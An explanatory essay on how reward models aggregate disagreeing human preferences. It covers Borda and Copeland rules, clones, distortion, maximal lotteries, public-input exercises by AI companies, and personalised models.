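Suppose a user asks whether to tell her brother that his business plan is bad, and the model has three possible answers:

- A: Tell him plainly that it will fail.
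- B: Tell him, but start with what is good about it.
- C: Say nothing unless he asks.

Of 100 raters, 51 rank A > B > C. The other 49 find A harsh and rank B > C > A. A majority of 51 to 49 prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest Borda score, with 149 to A's 102 and C's 49.

The reward model gives B the highest score. Halpern and colleagues state the general result that the reward model ranks answers by Borda score if engineers have unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs and the model can give each answer any score. This happens because the best-fitting scores predict each answer's average win rate exactly. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the answer that wins more often must score higher. Ernst Zermelo found the underlying equation in 1929 while working out how to score tournaments.

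Only the averages have to be right. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best fit in this example is:

| | Raters who think so | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | 51% | 33% |
| A is better than C | 51% | 69% |
| B is better than C | 100% | 82% |

A wins 51% of its comparisons on average in both columns. But anyone who inferred the raters' opinions from the scores would conclude that two-thirds of them preferred B to A.

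B is a defensible choice because nobody ranks it last. Borda's method favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate, and its critics complain that this rewards blandness. The engineers may not know they have chosen this method. Halpern and colleagues report that many companies first replace split judgements with the majority's choice, so that a 51 to 49 split is recorded as "A is better". A reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, which is known as Copeland's rule. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first. An engineer who thinks she is only cleaning up noisy data has therefore switched from Borda's method to Copeland's rule, which changes the advice about the brother from B to A.

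*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews attempts to make this choice deliberately. Training minimises a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit, and different losses amount to different voting rules. Engineers could therefore pick a rule first and then find a loss to match it. The paper lists who should pick the rule as an open problem.

### Counting the same advice twice

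Language models often give the same advice in slightly different words. Suppose the engineers add A′, a clumsier wording of A, and every rater ranks it just below A. The Borda scores become:

- A: 51 × 3 + 49 × 1 = 202
- B: 51 × 1 + 49 × 3 = 198
- A′: 51 × 2 = 102
- C: 49 × 2 = 98

A now wins, although no rater has changed her mind about A, B or C. A gains 100 points because everyone prefers it to its copy, while B gains only 49.

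*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard method has this weakness and proposes giving less weight to answers with close neighbours. If the two versions of A each count half as much as B or C, and an answer's comparison with itself counts as a tie, B wins 66% of its weighted comparisons and A wins 59%, so B comes first again. The proof covers only near-copies that divide the raters almost evenly, which A and A′ do not. In an experiment with neural networks, near-copies affected the standard method's scores significantly more than the weighted method's.

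Somebody still has to define what makes two answers close. A measure based on wording could treat "Take the tablets with food" and "Don't take the tablets with food" as nearly identical because they differ by one word, even though they give opposite instructions.

### Overruling everybody

The Borda result applies to a reward model that can score each answer separately. Real reward models also have to score answers that no rater has seen, so they rely on features that many answers share. As a result, they can violate even the Pareto condition, scoring one answer above another that every rater prefers.

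Suppose every rater thinks the best answer to a question has two paragraphs, that one paragraph is slightly too short, and that ten are far too many. A very simple reward model might score answers by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each paragraph. When engineers fit it to these opinions, it will subtract, because that is the only way to rank the ten-paragraph answer last. It then scores one paragraph above two, though every rater prefers two.

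Nobody would build a reward model this crude, but Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that the same failure can occur with a large family of loss functions whenever the score is a weighted sum of features. They report that later work extended the result to more flexible models. The proof doesn't show how common such failures are, but even a dictatorship meets the standard that these models can fail.

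### What comparisons leave out

Like a ballot, a comparison doesn't record how strongly someone prefers one option. The Bradley–Terry formula usually can't recover this, because companies pool comparisons from many different people. It could if one rater judged A against B a hundred times, forgetting her answer each time. People who barely care choose less consistently, so the number of times she chose A would show how strongly she preferred it.

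In a hypothetical group of 100 people, everyone slightly prefers A to B, by 0.41 points on the score scale, and so chooses A 60% of the time. In a second group, 75 people prefer A by 1.39 points and choose it 80% of the time, while the other 25 prefer B by 10 points and almost never choose A. A wins about 60% of comparisons in both groups, but choosing A over B raises total welfare by 41 points in the first group and lowers it by 146 in the second. A method that uses only the pooled results cannot distinguish the two groups.

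Gölz and colleagues calculated how costly this can be. They gave everyone utilities between 0 and 1 and divided the best average utility that any model could achieve by the average that a training method achieves. In the worst possible population, this ratio is the method's *distortion*. It depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. With β at 10, someone who prefers an answer by 0.1 chooses it 73% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 0.5 chooses it 99% of the time. For large β, the results are roughly:

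| | Model free to change | Model must stay close to its earlier behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per rater | at least β/2 | at least β/2 |
| Standard training | between β and a multiple of β² | grows exponentially with β, or has no limit |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |

The distortion of standard training has no upper limit when the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. With β at 10, even the best method achieves only about a fifth of the possible welfare for some populations. More reliable raters make the problem worse, because when people almost always choose the answer they prefer, their choices provide little information about how strongly they prefer it.

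These are worst cases for one question with unlimited comparisons, and they assume that the formula describes each individual correctly. They don't measure how much welfare a typical chatbot loses, but they are a reason to avoid the standard method when raters disagree strongly.

Asking each rater for a second comparison can show whether an even split reflects indifference or disagreement. If raters choose a blunt answer over a gentle one half the time, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer bluntness and half may hate it. If each rater compares two similar pairs, indifferent raters will choose the same style twice about half the time, while divided raters will nearly always do so. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify which kinds of people the population contains and in what proportions. Engineers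 could then pursue goals that one comparison per rater can't support, such as maximizing the product of people's utilities instead of the sum. An answer worth 2 to each of two people would then beat an answer worth 3 to one and 1 to the other, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

This works only if the company records who made which comparison and uses that information. Standard training and Nash learning use only how often each answer beats each of the others, and Gölz and colleagues show that adding more comparisons does not change their lower bound. The *Community Alignment* dataset, one attempt to supply better data, contains about 200,000 comparisons from more than 3,000 people in five languages. For 2,599 of its prompts, each comparison has at least ten judgements from people who also judged the same other prompts.

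### Drawing an answer by lot

A reward model puts all answers on one scale, so it can't represent a majority cycle. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer A to B, 60 prefer B to C, and 55 prefer C to A. A *maximal lottery* picks an answer at random, with probabilities chosen so that raters would not, on average, prefer the results of any other lottery. Here it picks A with probability 2/7, B with 1/7 and C with 4/7. Compared with always answering A, for instance, it loses by 40 votes when it picks B and wins by 10 votes when it picks C, but it picks C four times as often, so the average margin is zero.

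*Nash learning from human feedback* applies this to a whole language model. Engineers skip the scores and train the model so that raters prefer its answers to any rival model's at least half the time. In practice, they train it against versions of itself. The method's guarantee of β/2 is the best possible with one comparison per rater.

The maximal lottery does little for outvoted raters, though. When one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the lottery always chooses it, so without a penalty for change the user would always be advised to tell her brother plainly. The 49 raters would get their last choice every time, whereas standard training would have given them B, their favourite and the majority's second choice. Maximal lotteries ignore exact copies of an answer, but near-copies can still change the odds.

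### Asking the public

Companies have sometimes tried to choose openly whose judgements to use, and less often the rule for combining them. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and a non-profit organisation asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI system should follow. The participants proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals on Polis, an online platform. Anthropic then trained a model to criticise and revise its own answers using the principles that had wide agreement. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's standard principles. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about being accessible to people with disabilities, to those for its Claude 3 models.

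*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as a more democratic kind of training, but objects that principles chosen by most participants would govern the model even when people who disagreed with them used it. The shopkeeper could make the same complaint about the road, but she had a vote, and the model's users may not have had one.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) recounts that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, funded ten teams across twelve countries to test other methods. The teams encountered shifting opinions, unrepresentative participants and questions on which people were too divided for their views to be combined easily.

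In 2025 OpenAI tried a larger exercise on its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and a third of whom lived in the United States. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the choices. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

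An average agreement of 80% with the Spec could mean that everyone disagrees with it on a fifth of questions, or that a persistent minority, a fifth of the people, disagrees with it on nearly everything. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among them for later research.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning participants' responses into proposed changes to its Model Spec. In the first, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and kept the proposals that brought the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. OpenAI's staff then decided which changes to adopt, without putting them to a vote. They accepted some, including new wording on political content, rejected a proposal to allow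 political content tailored to particular audiences, and put off one to allow erotica for adults. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

This makes the exercise closer to a consultation than to a vote, and OpenAI acknowledges most of its weaknesses. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that companies have explored such methods without meaningfully adopting them. The exercise is evidence against that conclusion, because the public did change a document that guides how OpenAI trains its models, though only in ways OpenAI agreed to.

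*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) is a newer attempt to record people's reasons in a form that others can check. It paired disputed prompts with criteria drawn from participants, such as what a good answer should include or avoid. Scores based on these criteria predicted rankings that the researchers had held back and revealed differences between OpenAI's models. The project produced a method and a dataset, but hasn't itself given the public a decision to make.

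### Whose preferences count

All these methods require choosing whose judgements to combine, and that choice can matter as much as the rule for combining them. If a hospital uses an AI system to help decide which patients get kidneys, the system's developer could consult paid raters, the doctors who use the system, the patients, or the citizens who pay for the hospital.

Raters are the easiest to reach, but Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) note in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the people with a stake in a system usually aren't the ones who label its data. A rater may spend a minute on a case and never learn which patient received the kidney. Doctors know far more and can stop using a bad system, though they may favour their own patients or whatever saves them time.

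Patients, including those the system will rank last, have the most to lose. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone affected as a stakeholder, and suggest that organisations with technical knowledge could represent people who lack it. A patients' charity might do this well, but whom the charity represents would still be in question. Citizens already have institutions for deciding together and can hold officials to account. But a model that people use in a hundred countries has no single body of citizens that a panel from 19 countries could represent in miniature.

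Raters can also answer only the questions they are asked. Someone who is asked to compare two rankings of patients can't reply that a computer shouldn't rank patients at all. Bachmann and colleagues therefore want the people affected to have a say at every stage, starting with whether to build the system. They accept that some groups may deserve more weight at some stages and want a democratic body to set the weights, though that body would also need members and a voting rule.

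A developer could also limit how much outvoted people can lose. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to maximise total welfare while capping the harm to any person or group, provided that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of known features. They illustrate the method with people's real preferences about kidney allocation and other subjects. Such a cap would give some protection to a patient whose loss would barely reduce total welfare, though someone has to decide how much harm to allow.

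### A different model for each user

Engineers may not need to resolve much of this disagreement, because the 51 who like A and the 49 who like B can get different advice about their brothers. Engineers can train several reward models for different groups, or one model with a few settings that they estimate from each user's choices. Everyone then gets the answer they prefer, even if most people prefer another.

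*Positive Alignment* describes some related designs. A model could present all the defensible answers, giving the user the case for A, B and C. It could let her choose a perspective within safe limits. Or it could give each answer as often as people hold it. Based on first choices, it would answer A 51% of the time and B 49%, as if it drew one rater's ballot for each conversation.

For a private question, letting the user choose seems clearly better than asking 100 strangers to vote. But Halpern and colleagues mention the risk that a model fitted to one person will give her only views she already holds. The advice also affects the brother, and nobody asked him how he would like to hear the news.

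The brother can probably put up with a tactless sister, but a tenant is in a worse position if his landlord uses a model to write letters that frighten him into leaving. The landlord may be happy with a model that matches his preferences exactly, but giving the tenant his own model doesn't stop the letters. Political messages also affect people who never see them, because they can change an election. In these cases, personal settings have the same problem as Sen's private choices, because someone has to decide where one person's private sphere ends.

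Personal settings also don't help when two people share one conversation. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three language models the ratings of two users who had to pick one of five options together. In one case, the first user rated option C at 1 and option D at 4, while the second rated C at 9 and D at 4. C has the higher total, 10 against 8, but D has the higher minimum, 4 against 1, so it is better for the less satisfied user. When Du told the models to choose a reasonable way to combine the ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus picked C, and Claude Sonnet 5 picked D.

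Du collected 1,200 cases in which the two rules disagreed, half with invented ratings and half with real film ratings. If the users didn't say how to combine their preferences, the models picked an option without asking between 93% and 98% of the time. The share of those picks that had the highest total varied a great deal:

| | Invented ratings | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 55.6% |
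| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 26.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 60.9% |

Repeating the same prompt changed GPT's choice in 8% of cases, Claude's in 20% and Qwen's in 10%. The models could apply either rule perfectly when Du named it, so the variation doesn't come from bad arithmetic. When users said they wanted to decide how to trade off their preferences, the models almost always laid out the alternatives and asked. Saying so is an easy remedy for two friends choosing a film, as long as they notice there is something to decide. However, two people with numerical ratings are a very simple group, and Du's results may not carry over to larger ones.

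### Preferences as evidence

*Positive Alignment* rejects the assumption behind all of this, that a model should do what some set of people prefer. In its view, people construct preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are useful data about how a model should behave but don't define it. A model that works as a mediator should be fair to both sides, and one that works as a tutor should meet the professional standards of teaching, even if pupils might well prefer a tutor that does their homework.

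Neuman (2026) similarly argues in *Justice After Identity* that a discriminatory policy wouldn't become just because a large majority supported it. For Neuman, a model that maximises the approval of a pool of raters is aligned with the procedure for collecting their approval, which may or may not lead to justice.

If preferences are evidence, their weight depends on more than how many people hold them. Suppose 99 raters like a friendly answer about medicine, and the hundredth, a pharmacist, rejects it because it recommends a dangerous dose. Borda's method and majority rule would both choose the friendly answer. Someone weighing evidence would follow the pharmacist and, like Hitzig and colleagues, would want to know the raters' reasons. The 49 who disliked the blunt advice might have a reason that the 51 had overlooked, or they might just have different tastes.

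This seems right about doses, where somebody can check who was correct, but it is harder to apply to tailored political messages. OpenAI worried that these could allow manipulation on a large scale, a risk that participants could not assess by judging one answer at a time. That is a good reason not to simply follow their rankings. But if a company is allowed to treat the public's preferences as evidence, it can also decide that the evidence is weak whenever it dislikes the result.

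*Positive Alignment* would base the standards for each role on fair deliberation among the people concerned. Deliberation may bring out the pharmacist's reason and change 99 minds. But people may understand one another perfectly after deliberating and still disagree about what a mediator owes each side, and they would then need a rule for deciding.
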